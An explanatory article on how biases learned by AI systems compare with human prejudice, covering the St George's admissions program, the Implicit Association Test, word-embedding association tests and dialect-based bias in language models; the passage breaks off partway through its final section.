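# How biases learned by AI systems relate to human prejudice, and how they are detected and named

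## What counts as a bias or a prejudice, and how audits look for one

AI systems learn patterns from data, and some of those patterns lead them to treat groups of people differently even though no programmer wrote a rule telling them to. Researchers call such a pattern a learned bias. Many learned biases resemble human racism or sexism, some run in the opposite direction, and a few match no human prejudice that anyone has described. Telling these apart requires an audit, which is a structured test of how a system treats different groups, and a measurement of how people behave in the same situation. It also requires careful wording, because "biased", "prejudiced" and "discriminatory" mean different things.

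A very clear early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, its vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the human assessors rejected about three-quarters of some 2,500 yearly applicants at this stage, and about 70 percent of the rest later received an offer. Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote rules that reproduced their choices. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reports that he kept adjusting the program until by 1979 its scores showed a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

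The application form did not ask about race. The school inferred it from surname and place of birth, which served as proxies, features that stand in for group membership because they correlate with it. Higher scores were worse, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, saw the effect by chance in November 1986 while walking past an office where an administrator was running the program. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes asking the administrator to enter a half-finished application as "male/Caucasian" and then as "female/non Caucasian". The score rose from 19 to 37, an increase exactly equal to the two penalties combined. With the higher score, the applicant would have been rejected instead of interviewed.

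Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. It found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the finding (Hansard, *St Georges Medical School*, 1988). Perhaps 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year were refused an interview this way. Lowry and Macpherson attribute the refusals to sex or racial origin, but Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) counts only non-Caucasian applicants among the 60.

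The St George's program is one of the simplest cases of a machine copying people. It was designed to reproduce the panel's own verdicts, and its author had measured how closely it did so. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that it "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting" what was already there. That is nearly right, but a high correlation over all applicants is compatible with a race penalty somewhat larger or smaller than the panel's, so the figure is better evidence of the bias's source than of its size. St George's is also unusual because the weights, though fitted to past decisions, were written into the program as explicit rules. IEEE Spectrum points out that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that this school was caught because it had written its discrimination down. Most later systems store what they learn in numerical settings that nobody can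 read in this way, so auditors usually have to test them from the outside.

### Bias, prejudice, stereotype, discrimination

In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as a systematic deviation from some norm. The kind of bias depends on the norm chosen. Their example is a university model that predicts which students will succeed. The model has a statistical bias if its predictions differ systematically from past records, and a moral bias if they depend in an illegitimate way on a student's gender. Either can occur without the other. If racism at the university has held minority students back, a model that reproduces the records perfectly will predict lower success for such students without any statistical bias. The St George's program had a similar problem, because it closely matched the panel's gradings and so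 reproduced the prejudice in them.

Some definitions of bias include a moral judgment. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) calls a technology biased only if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favor of others. This excludes systematic errors with no unfair outcome, as well as unfair outcomes that occur only once. The definition is reasonable but awkward for auditors, who would have to decide what is fair before they could report a measurement. The neutral sense avoids this problem by defining a bias as a systematic shift in a system's output that is caused by or correlated with some feature of the input. Whether the shift is wrong is a separate question.

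Abeba Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that critics object to the term "algorithmic bias" because they think it makes racism and misogyny sound palatable and makes harm look like an accident for which no one is responsible. The worry is fair, but it is more a reason to add what sort of bias was found than to drop the neutral description.

The other three words come from the study of people. A prejudice is a negative or positive attitude that a person holds towards a group and its members. A stereotype is a belief or association that links a group with a trait or a role, such as women with nursing. Discrimination means treating people worse because of their group, or applying a rule that burdens their group without justification. A person can hold a prejudice and never have the chance to act on it. An employer who doesn't dislike women can still turn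 them away because of a stereotype about family commitments.

That last possibility matters for St George's. Collier says flatly that many of the staff were racist and sexist. Lowry and Macpherson mention other motives that selectors might have, such as the expectation that women will take time off for children or the suspicion that people with foreign names speak poor English. They add that the second excuse did not apply at St George's, because everyone who applied on the standard form would have had a good command of English. The program would have come out the same whatever the motives, because it copied only the selectors' decisions. We can therefore be confident that the school discriminated through the program, but we can't tell from the program's 15 points whether contempt or a lazy generalization lay behind the original gradings.

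### Implicit bias and the test that measures it

Psychologists also describe implicit biases, which are associations that affect a person's responses even though the person does not endorse or report them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but distrusts feedback from female colleagues. The idea appeals to people who study AI because a system trained on human writing might also carry associations that never appear in its explicit statements.

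The best-known instrument is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, using flowers and insects. Participants sort words as fast as possible using two keys. Pleasant words share a key with flower names in one round and with insect names in another. People are faster when the shared key joins things they already associate, so the score compares speed and errors between the two rounds. Social versions use the same design with different categories; for example, "female" shares a key first with "family" and then with "career". In one review with over 700,000 participants, more than 70 percent of white participants found it easier to pair black faces with negative words and white faces with positive ones.

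Hardly anyone doubts that this result holds on average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the most stable findings in recent psychology. The disagreement is about what an individual's score means, including how well it predicts behavior. Across several meta-analyses, implicit measures correlate with behavior at between .14 and .37, so the scores account for roughly 2 to 14 percent of the variation in what people do. Critics think this is too little to predict who will discriminate against whom. Defenders reply that correlations of this size are normal in social science; for example, SAT scores correlate with first-year college grades at about .24.

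The other part concerns whether the IAT measures anything that a questionnaire would miss. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that it mostly does not, and that the low correlations between IAT scores and self-reports reflect measurement error rather than unconscious attitudes. By the meta-analytic estimate Schimmack discusses, even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in behavior beyond what self-reports explain. The results depend heavily on the statistical model. Vianello and Bar-Anan, who defend the test, gave implicit political attitudes a weight of 0.66 in predicting people's past votes; Schimmack modeled the same data and got 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because these two competent analyses disagree so much, outsiders should probably not be very confident in either.

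Still, opinion has moved towards the critics. Corneille and Gawronski argue for the claim in the title of their 2024 paper, *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, even though Gawronski has spent much of his career studying implicit measures. The dispute continued in late 2025, when Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) criticized a newer study for again failing to show that implicit and explicit attitudes are separate.

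These problems weaken the IAT as a basis for comparison with machines less than one might expect. A system trained on the writing of millions of people resembles a population more than it resembles one person like Frank, and the test works better for populations. Average scores by US city, for instance, predict racial disparities in police shootings. A harder problem is that a language model has no reaction time, so an auditor has to measure something else, usually how closely two words are associated mathematically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a warning from cognitive psychologists that applying tests like the IAT to algorithms uncritically can mislead, because humans and algorithms are so different.

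### How a system acquires a bias

A system can become biased by imitating biased decisions, as happened at St George's. A program trained on the past decisions of admissions panels or recruiters learns the habits of the people who made them. A system can also pick up bias from text. When it is trained on a large body of writing, it learns which words occur near which others. If writers mention nurses mostly alongside women, it learns to associate the two, even though nobody has made a decision about a particular nurse.

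Scarce data can bias a system even when the records contain no prejudice. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a developer who builds a collection of faces by downloading pictures of celebrities. The collection has few pictures of people from groups with few celebrities, so the resulting system makes more mistakes on members of those groups. Cleaning the data can also create a shortage. Developers who try to remove toxic material by filtering out pages with blocklisted words also remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including plain discussion of sexual health in LGBTQ communities.

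A badly chosen target of prediction is easier to overlook. A university can't measure "success" directly, so its model has to predict something measurable, such as first-year grades. Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year that fade by the second. A model that predicts first-year grades will then rank these students lower than one that predicts second-year grades, even if both use data on the same students and the records are equally accurate. The lower ranking hurts these students if the university uses it to decide admissions, but it may help them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra tutoring.

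After their initial training, language models go through post-training, in which developers shape how a model behaves towards users, often by having people rate its answers. The model can pick up the raters' own preferences. Their ratings can also teach it to avoid offensive statements without changing the underlying associations. A system can also acquire a bias after release, from the results of its own choices. If police software sends more patrols to a district, officers will make more arrests there, and those arrests then look like a reason to send even more patrols. A university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so it has no data with which to correct mistaken rejections.

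Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted such routes into three kinds in the 1990s, and people still use their scheme. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the technology, usually before it. Technical bias arises in solving a design problem, for example when designers turn something qualitative into a number. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when pupils whose culture prizes cooperation play American educational games that reward competition. Friedman and colleagues stress that designers can almost always find the first two kinds while building a system, but can find emergent bias only once people are using the system.

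St George's is a pure case of preexisting bias. Newer systems fit the categories less neatly. Using first-year grades is a technical choice, but it does harm only because of difficulties that minority students already face. Post-training can pass on the raters' attitudes, which is preexisting bias, or distort a model's behavior in ways no rater wanted, which looks technical. The categories are more useful for asking what caused a bias than for classifying whole systems.

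### Three designs for an audit

An association test measures how strongly a system links group words with trait words. It is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and it can be used on systems that make no decisions about people. Because it doesn't examine decisions, it cannot show that anyone is treated worse. A model may link women with family and still rank female engineers fairly, just as a person's IAT score is only weak evidence of how that person behaves. The result also depends on which words the auditor picks.

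A paired test submits two inputs that differ only in a group signal and compares the decisions. Collier's request to the administrator was a paired test with one pair. Everything else in the application stayed the same, so the change in sex and ethnicity must have caused the change in score. No other design gives such direct evidence about cause. One pair was enough because the program applied fixed rules. With human recruiters, or with a language model whose answers vary, an auditor needs many pairs and some statistics. Because Collier changed sex and ethnicity together, the 18 points alone could not show how much was due to each. A signal can also convey more than group membership. In the United States, distinctively Black names are also associated with lower social class, so an employer who reacts to one may be reacting to class as well as race.

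An outcome audit compares real results between groups, such as selection rates or error rates, without changing the inputs. It is the only one of the three designs that counts actual people who lost something, and US employment law relies on it to determine whether one group's selection rate is low enough to amount to adverse impact. Its weakness is that groups can differ in other ways that affect the results, and these differences can produce a gap without discrimination or hide discrimination that exists.

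A careless audit that looked only at the student body would have missed the bias at St George's, which was plain in the interview list. About 12 percent of the school's students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, even though St George's marked down applicants with such names. Younge explains that many of these students had failed to get in by the normal route, achieved the exam grades anyway, and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Some 37 percent of the non-Caucasian entrants came in that way, compared with 11 percent of the Caucasian ones.

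A better outcome audit starts with everyone who applied and accounts for their qualifications. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) did this in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*. They followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990 and compared offers and acceptances by ethnic group. An earlier analysis of 1981 applicants found that those with non-European surnames were less likely to get in, even after allowing for academic qualifications. A gap that remains after this adjustment is stronger evidence of bias than a raw gap, but the adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

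### What paired tests find in people

We can compare a machine's bias with a human one only if people have been tested in a similar way. Economists have tested for bias in hiring by sending employers fictitious résumés. In the classic experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, for jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. They assigned the names at random. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The callback rate was therefore about 50 percent higher for white names. Better credentials also helped résumés with white names considerably more than those with Black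 names.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a far larger version, published in 2022. They sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer made contact by 2.1 percentage points, a relative drop of a little under a tenth. The two experiments covered different employers and different kinds of job, so the difference between their results isn't good evidence of a decline over time. The newer experiment also showed how unevenly employers discriminate. The fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some firms clearly favored men and others clearly favored women.

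An auditor can compare a machine's results with these numbers, for this country and this kind of job. The numbers also show how much there is to compare, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every bias an audit finds.

Describing a bias involves identifying what triggers it. At St George's, the trigger was a surname or birthplace rather than race itself, so a Black applicant born in Britain with an English surname presumably escaped the penalty. It also involves identifying who is disadvantaged and compared with whom, since a machine may not disadvantage the same groups that people do. Where the bias came from also matters, but this is rarely as easy to establish as it was at St George's, where the program's author had fitted it to a panel's gradings.

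The last question is whether the bias matches a human pattern, and favoring the same group is not enough to show that it does. A hiring model might favor white names, as employers do on average, but apply the same small penalty to Black names at every company that buys it. Discrimination by human recruiters occurs mostly at a minority of firms, so an applicant rejected by one can still try another.

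## Word associations that match human implicit attitudes

The best-known evidence that machines absorb human biases comes from word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers and make no decisions about people. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) applied the word lists that psychologists use in the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to word embeddings and found every human association they looked for. Later work has mostly supported their findings about gender, but their finding about race, which sounds more like prejudice, is much harder to interpret than it first seemed.

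### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, typically with about 300 entries. A program processes a huge amount of text and adjusts the vectors until words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup" and "drink", so their vectors end up close together even if the two words seldom appear in the same sentence. Developers have used embeddings in web search, in software that reads résumés and in programs that judge whether a review is favorable, so a bias in the vectors can carry over into products. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used GloVe, an existing embedding built from about 840 billion words of web text.

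The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose vectors had only two entries, and "cat" was (4, 3), "dog" was (3, 4) and "invoice" was (3, −4). Each vector has length 5. For "cat" and "dog", the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 25 gives a similarity of 0.96. For "cat" and "invoice", they add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is zero.

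### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces the IAT's reaction times with cosine similarity. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, the auditor calculates how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

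The effect size d compares the two target lists and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

Here is a tiny example with invented similarities.

| Target word | love | peace | filth | poison | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| tulip | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |
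| wasp | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| flea | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |

The flower scores average 0.20 and the insect scores average −0.10, a difference of 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.158, gives a d of about 1.9, where the maximum possible is 2.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the target words into new groups and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. Four words can be split into two labeled pairs in only six ways, including the original, so the probability in this toy test can't fall below one in six. The real test has 25 flowers and 25 insects, which can be split in more than 100 trillion ways.

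A large effect size means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, even if no flower lies very close to "love". If every similarity in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9.

### The same direction as people

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues began with flowers and insects because nearly everyone agrees that flowers are more pleasant. They then tested race and gender, and in every test they used words from the original psychological studies. These are the effect sizes for people and for GloVe.

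| Association | People (IAT) | GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 (32 people) | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 (32 people) | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 (26 people) | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 (38,797 people) | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 (28,108 people) | 1.06 |
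| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 (83 people) | 1.24 |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain that the sizes of IAT and WEAT effects can't be compared, so the fourth row does not show that GloVe is two and a half times as sexist about careers as the public. Psychologists get an IAT effect size by testing many people, several times each. In the WEAT the "subjects" are words, so the effect size depends on how much one name differs from another. GloVe gives something like the average association of everyone whose writing went into it, and doesn't show how much those writers disagree. The table can therefore show only whether the human and GloVe associations have the same direction, which they do in all six cases. When *Science* published the work in 2017, the title no longer said that language "necessarily" contains "human biases" but that it contains "human-like biases",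 which is closer to what the evidence shows.

They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. The white names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. To connect this with hiring, they assumed that closeness to words like "joy" and "love" could stand in for an invitation to interview. That is a big assumption, because no program read a résumé and a recruiter can find a name pleasant but still reject the application.

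### When the association is accurate

Some associations in embeddings also match real-world statistics. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how much closer the words for 50 occupations were to female words than to male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, according to US labor statistics. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Taylor, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

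Caliskan-Islam and colleagues count any prior information as a bias and reserve "prejudice" for biases that do harm. By this definition, associating nurses with women is a prejudice only if it does harm, so the same vector could count as a prejudice in one program but not in another. That may suit engineers, but in ordinary usage a prejudice is an attitude. An embedding that places "nurse" near "woman" contains a stereotype, and stereotypes can be accurate on average.

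An accurate stereotype can still harm an individual when a system applies it to them. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) imagine a search engine that uses a word embedding to rank the web pages of doctoral students in computer science. If two pages differ only in that one belongs to John and the other to Mary, the search engine ranks John's higher because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names. Most programmers are men, but that statistic doesn't help rank these pages, because Mary's page already shows that she studies computer science.

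The correlation of 0.90 also doesn't show that the embedding correctly represents the size of the gaps between occupations, because doubling every gap would leave the correlation unchanged. An association can be defended as accurate only if there is a fact to check it against. The share of nurses who are women is such a fact, but there is no comparable statistic for how pleasant people named Jamal are.

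### The programmer and the homemaker

Bolukbasi and colleagues are better known for the analogy in their paper's title. They studied an embedding that the program word2vec produced from Google News articles, and they remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias in text by professional journalists. The word vectors in such an embedding can be added and subtracted. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The same steps starting from "computer programmer" lead to "homemaker".

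The analogy became a standard but misleading illustration of sexism in machines. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the usual software never returns a word that appears in the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to X", it cannot answer "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. They removed this rule and ran the famous examples again. With "he" and "she", the answer for "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "doctor". For "computer programmer", it changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

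This doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased, however. Without the rule against repeating a word from the question, the arithmetic often does exactly that. "Man is to king as woman is to X" then gives "king", and accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies falls from 74 percent to 21 percent. The method might therefore well answer "doctor" whether or not the embedding had a gender bias, so analogies are poor evidence either for or against bias. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and object only to this way of demonstrating them.

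Evidence from word analogies also depends heavily on which results researchers choose to print, because a long enough list of results can support almost any claim. In 2019 Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally run the query backwards and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". A later version of their paper included "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone". When Nissim and colleagues repeated that query, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average.

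Bolukbasi and colleagues had better evidence than the analogy in their title. They ranked occupations in a word embedding along a line from "she" to "he", a method that rules out no answers in advance. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist ranked as the most female, and maestro, skipper and protege as the most male. American crowd workers agreed that the embedding's biases match common gender stereotypes. Counting phrases would have given the wrong result for nurses, because people tend to leave out what they take for granted and so write "male nurse" several times as often as "female nurse".

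### When rarity looks like hostility

The racial result is harder to trust because distinctively Black names are rarer in most text than distinctively white ones, and rarity alone can raise the score. Several Black names were so rare in GloVe's web text that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to leave them out.

People use positive words more often than negative ones, so pleasant words tend to be common and unpleasant words rare. Embedding programs tend to put common words near common words and rare words near rare words, partly regardless of meaning. A rare name therefore tends to end up near rare words, a disproportionate number of which are unpleasant. If the Black names on the list are rarer than the white ones, the WEAT will produce a positive "anti-Black" score even if nobody wrote anything hostile.

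Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found strong evidence of this on Twitter. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and trained one embedding on tweets from all the areas. They then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, which gave them a WEAT score for each one. At first the scores seemed meaningful, because areas with higher anti-Black scores also had more racial bias on the IAT. The correlation was 0.23, and the link held after they controlled for poverty, education, population density and region.

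Then they added one more control, the share of Black names among all the test's names that appeared in an area's tweets. The IAT coefficient dropped to 0.06, and none of the five measures of racial animus was still significantly related to the WEAT. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, and the WEAT gave high scores in those areas. An earlier result had been a warning sign, because areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment in surveys had *lower* anti-Black scores.

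This is a serious problem for anyone using a WEAT to compare racism across cities, newspapers or decades. Its implications for the original result are less clear, because Van Loon and colleagues explained differences between areas in small word2vec embeddings. Rarity might account for all, some or little of the score in a single, much larger embedding like GloVe.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for the same frequency effect in four language models, using 3,757 American first names. In Google's BERT, rarer minority names were more strongly associated with unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. The correlation disappeared with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and there was none in GPT-2 with either list. The effect is real but inconsistent across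 models and word lists, so an auditor has to check for it each time.

The gender results show the opposite pattern. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly it was associated with family rather than career, so rarity can't explain this stereotype.

Counting words directly in text is another way to test the racial result, without an embedding. In *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, Apsel and Jones measured how often words occur near each other, relative to what their individual frequencies would predict. In 67 million words of web text, nine of the ten associations from the *Science* paper appeared in these counts, including those in all three tests of racial names. The tenth, between mental illness and impermanence, appeared only when they compared the wider sets of words that two terms have in common.

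Apsel and Jones also examined the components of the scores. A WEAT score is a difference between two differences, so very different patterns can produce the same number. In the largest racial test, both Black and White names occurred more with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and the whole effect came from the wider margin for White names. It would be odd to describe this as hostility towards Black names. When they compared shared neighbors instead, Black names were more closely associated with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones in two of the three tests.

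The rarity problem may affect even the direct counts. A rare name never appears near most of the words on either list, and the method scores every such pair as zero. Many zeros on both lists would shrink the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words for rare names, which is roughly the pattern Apsel and Jones found.

In the career result, men's names occurred equally with career words and family words. Women's names occurred less often with career words than men's names did, and more often with family words. The usual label, "men with career, women with family", is therefore half wrong about the text, because only women's names followed the stereotype.

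### Gender comes through better than race

Researchers can also measure what an embedding associates with a group without using names. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as judges, nurses and thugs, on 17 scales, including gender, race, age, goodness and strength. Respondents guessed, for example, that about 42 percent of thugs and 47 percent of criminals are Black. Joseph and Morgan then used publicly available embeddings to place the same words on the same scales and checked how well the results matched the survey.

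Across all the methods tested, the average correlation was 0.32. The correlation depended more on which belief was measured than on which embedding or formula was used. Embeddings did well on gender and on links to institutions such as medicine and the family, but poorly on race and age. Garg and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

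Embeddings matched survey answers most closely on the scales where those answers differed most from one kind of person to another. Respondents saw large gender differences among the 57 kinds and much smaller racial ones, so embeddings had less to match on race. A dozen of the words, such as "mother" and "guy", are also gendered by definition, which makes gender easier to match. The closer match on gender therefore doesn't show that machines learn sexism more readily than racism. Joseph and Morgan say a list of heavily racialized identities might reverse the result.

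The methods were better at recovering a belief when it was more extreme, and extreme beliefs also tend to be ones that people share. On the scale for Black identity, the best method ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did badly with "liberal". The weak average for race is therefore not reassuring, because the racial stereotypes that the methods did recover were among the ugliest in the survey.

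The choice of test words also affects whether a bias appears to have been removed. Joseph and Morgan took an embedding from which Bolukbasi and colleagues' method had removed gender stereotypes, and compared it with people's beliefs about gender. The correlation was a negligible 0.05 for the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own 57 identities.

### Tests against human data

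The evidence still supports the claim that ordinary text contains patterns that match average human associations, most reliably about gender. Researchers have since tested this claim against people's IAT results, which is more demanding than checking whether the effects in text and in people point the same way.

Lynott and colleagues had tried this in 2012, in *Modelling the IAT*, by comparing word counts from the web with 16 IAT studies of 1,825 people. They argued that the IAT reflects the language around people more than their deep attitudes. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, made better predictions by adding people's ratings of how pleasant individual words are. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with IAT results, compared with 0.36 for the WEAT.

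A much larger comparison was less favourable to newer systems. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tried to predict the response times of 802,070 people on the gender and career IAT using 675 variants of 25 language models. If an embedding captures the associations behind the IAT, people should respond faster when the words are closer together in it. Just under half of the variants improved on a baseline that used only country and simple properties of the words, such as length and frequency. Small word2vec models built from British television subtitles did remarkably well.

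Large language models had the highest correlations, up to 0.66 in absolute value. But for these models and for GloVe, the relationship ran in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected, even though GloVe had closely matched people in 2016. The researchers considered whether post-training had caused the reversal, but it can't be the main reason because GloVe has no post-training. They suspect that the models are responding to the difference between personal names and ordinary nouns, which people also process at different speeds. If so, part of the correlation has nothing to do with gender.

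Differences between the human and machine measures may explain some of this confusion. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided the problem by using the same measure for both. They used existing data in which people and three language models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, were asked for the first three words that came to mind for each of the same cue words, about 12,000 in all. They linked the cues and answers into networks and calculated how strongly "woman" or "man" connects to adjectives such as "gentle" and "forceful".

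All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human one. "Muslim" had relatively negative associations in the human network and more positive ones in all three models, while "buddhist" had more negative associations in the models than in the human network. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases and reversed them. "African" had negative associations in all four networks. Although these models are now old, the results show that a system can share one human bias and reverse another.

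Reasoning before answering can also reduce bias in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots a word-sorting task modeled on the IAT, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. On a scale where 1 is fully stereotyped and 0 is neutral, reasoning cut Claude's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. Gemini and Llama hardly changed. GPT's score fell too, but that comparison involved two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations for words like "cause", which is neutral in itself but tends to appear next to bad things. Reasoning therefore doesn't weaken associations in general, but it does weaken social stereotypes in some models, possibly because of post-training.

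Apsel and Jones argue that any system sensitive to patterns in language, human or artificial, can pick up biased associations "even without holding biased attitudes or beliefs". That seems right, and it makes "prejudice" a poor name for what the WEAT detects. It also makes the match with people less surprising. Writers put their associations into text, and readers may pick up associations from it, so a correlation between text and IAT scores can't show which came first. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed that anyone explaining how prejudice spreads should first rule out that people simply absorb it with their language. That is a fair challenge, but their data don't show that people acquire prejudice this way.

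The word "implicit" may also not fit language models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined attitudes to Straattaal, a way of speaking that both people and models associate with youth, cities and lower social status. People's answers on the word association task were more consistent than the models', but the models' association scores agreed more closely with their explicit ratings than people's did. If a model's two scores move together, the association task may measure little beyond what the explicit ratings already measure.

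## Language models that pass direct tests but stereotype indirectly

Developers use post-training to keep chatbots from giving racist or sexist answers, and direct tests suggest that this has largely worked. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions that could not be answered from the information supplied, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly replied 98 percent of the time that it did not have enough information. Yet the same model produced strong stereotypes when researchers changed a speaker's dialect or asked it to sort words. Researchers have called these results "covert racism" and "implicit bias", terms from the study of people that only partly fit language models.

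### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long used an experiment called the matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this experiment for language models. The paper studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. For example, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks.

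Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with translations into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the model's probability for each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "brilliant". The sentence never mentions race. They used nine such sentences because small changes in wording can shift a model's predictions.

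Each adjective then gets a score:

score = mean over all pairs of log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standardized American English) ]

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 1.2 percent after the African American English version of a tweet and 1.0 percent after the other version. The ratio is 1.2, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.18. A positive score means that the adjective is more likely after the African American English version. The score doesn't depend on how often a model uses "lazy" in general, because that changes both probabilities by the same factor.

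Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test with unpaired tweets, which are more natural but differ in topic as well as dialect. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these models are now old, so the numbers below are historical.

### Adjectives from the 1930s

In 1933 psychologists gave Americans a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described particular ethnic groups. Others repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Hofmann and colleagues used the 37 adjectives that every model stores as a single unit of text. They ranked these by dialect score, then again using sentences that named race openly, such as "The black person is".

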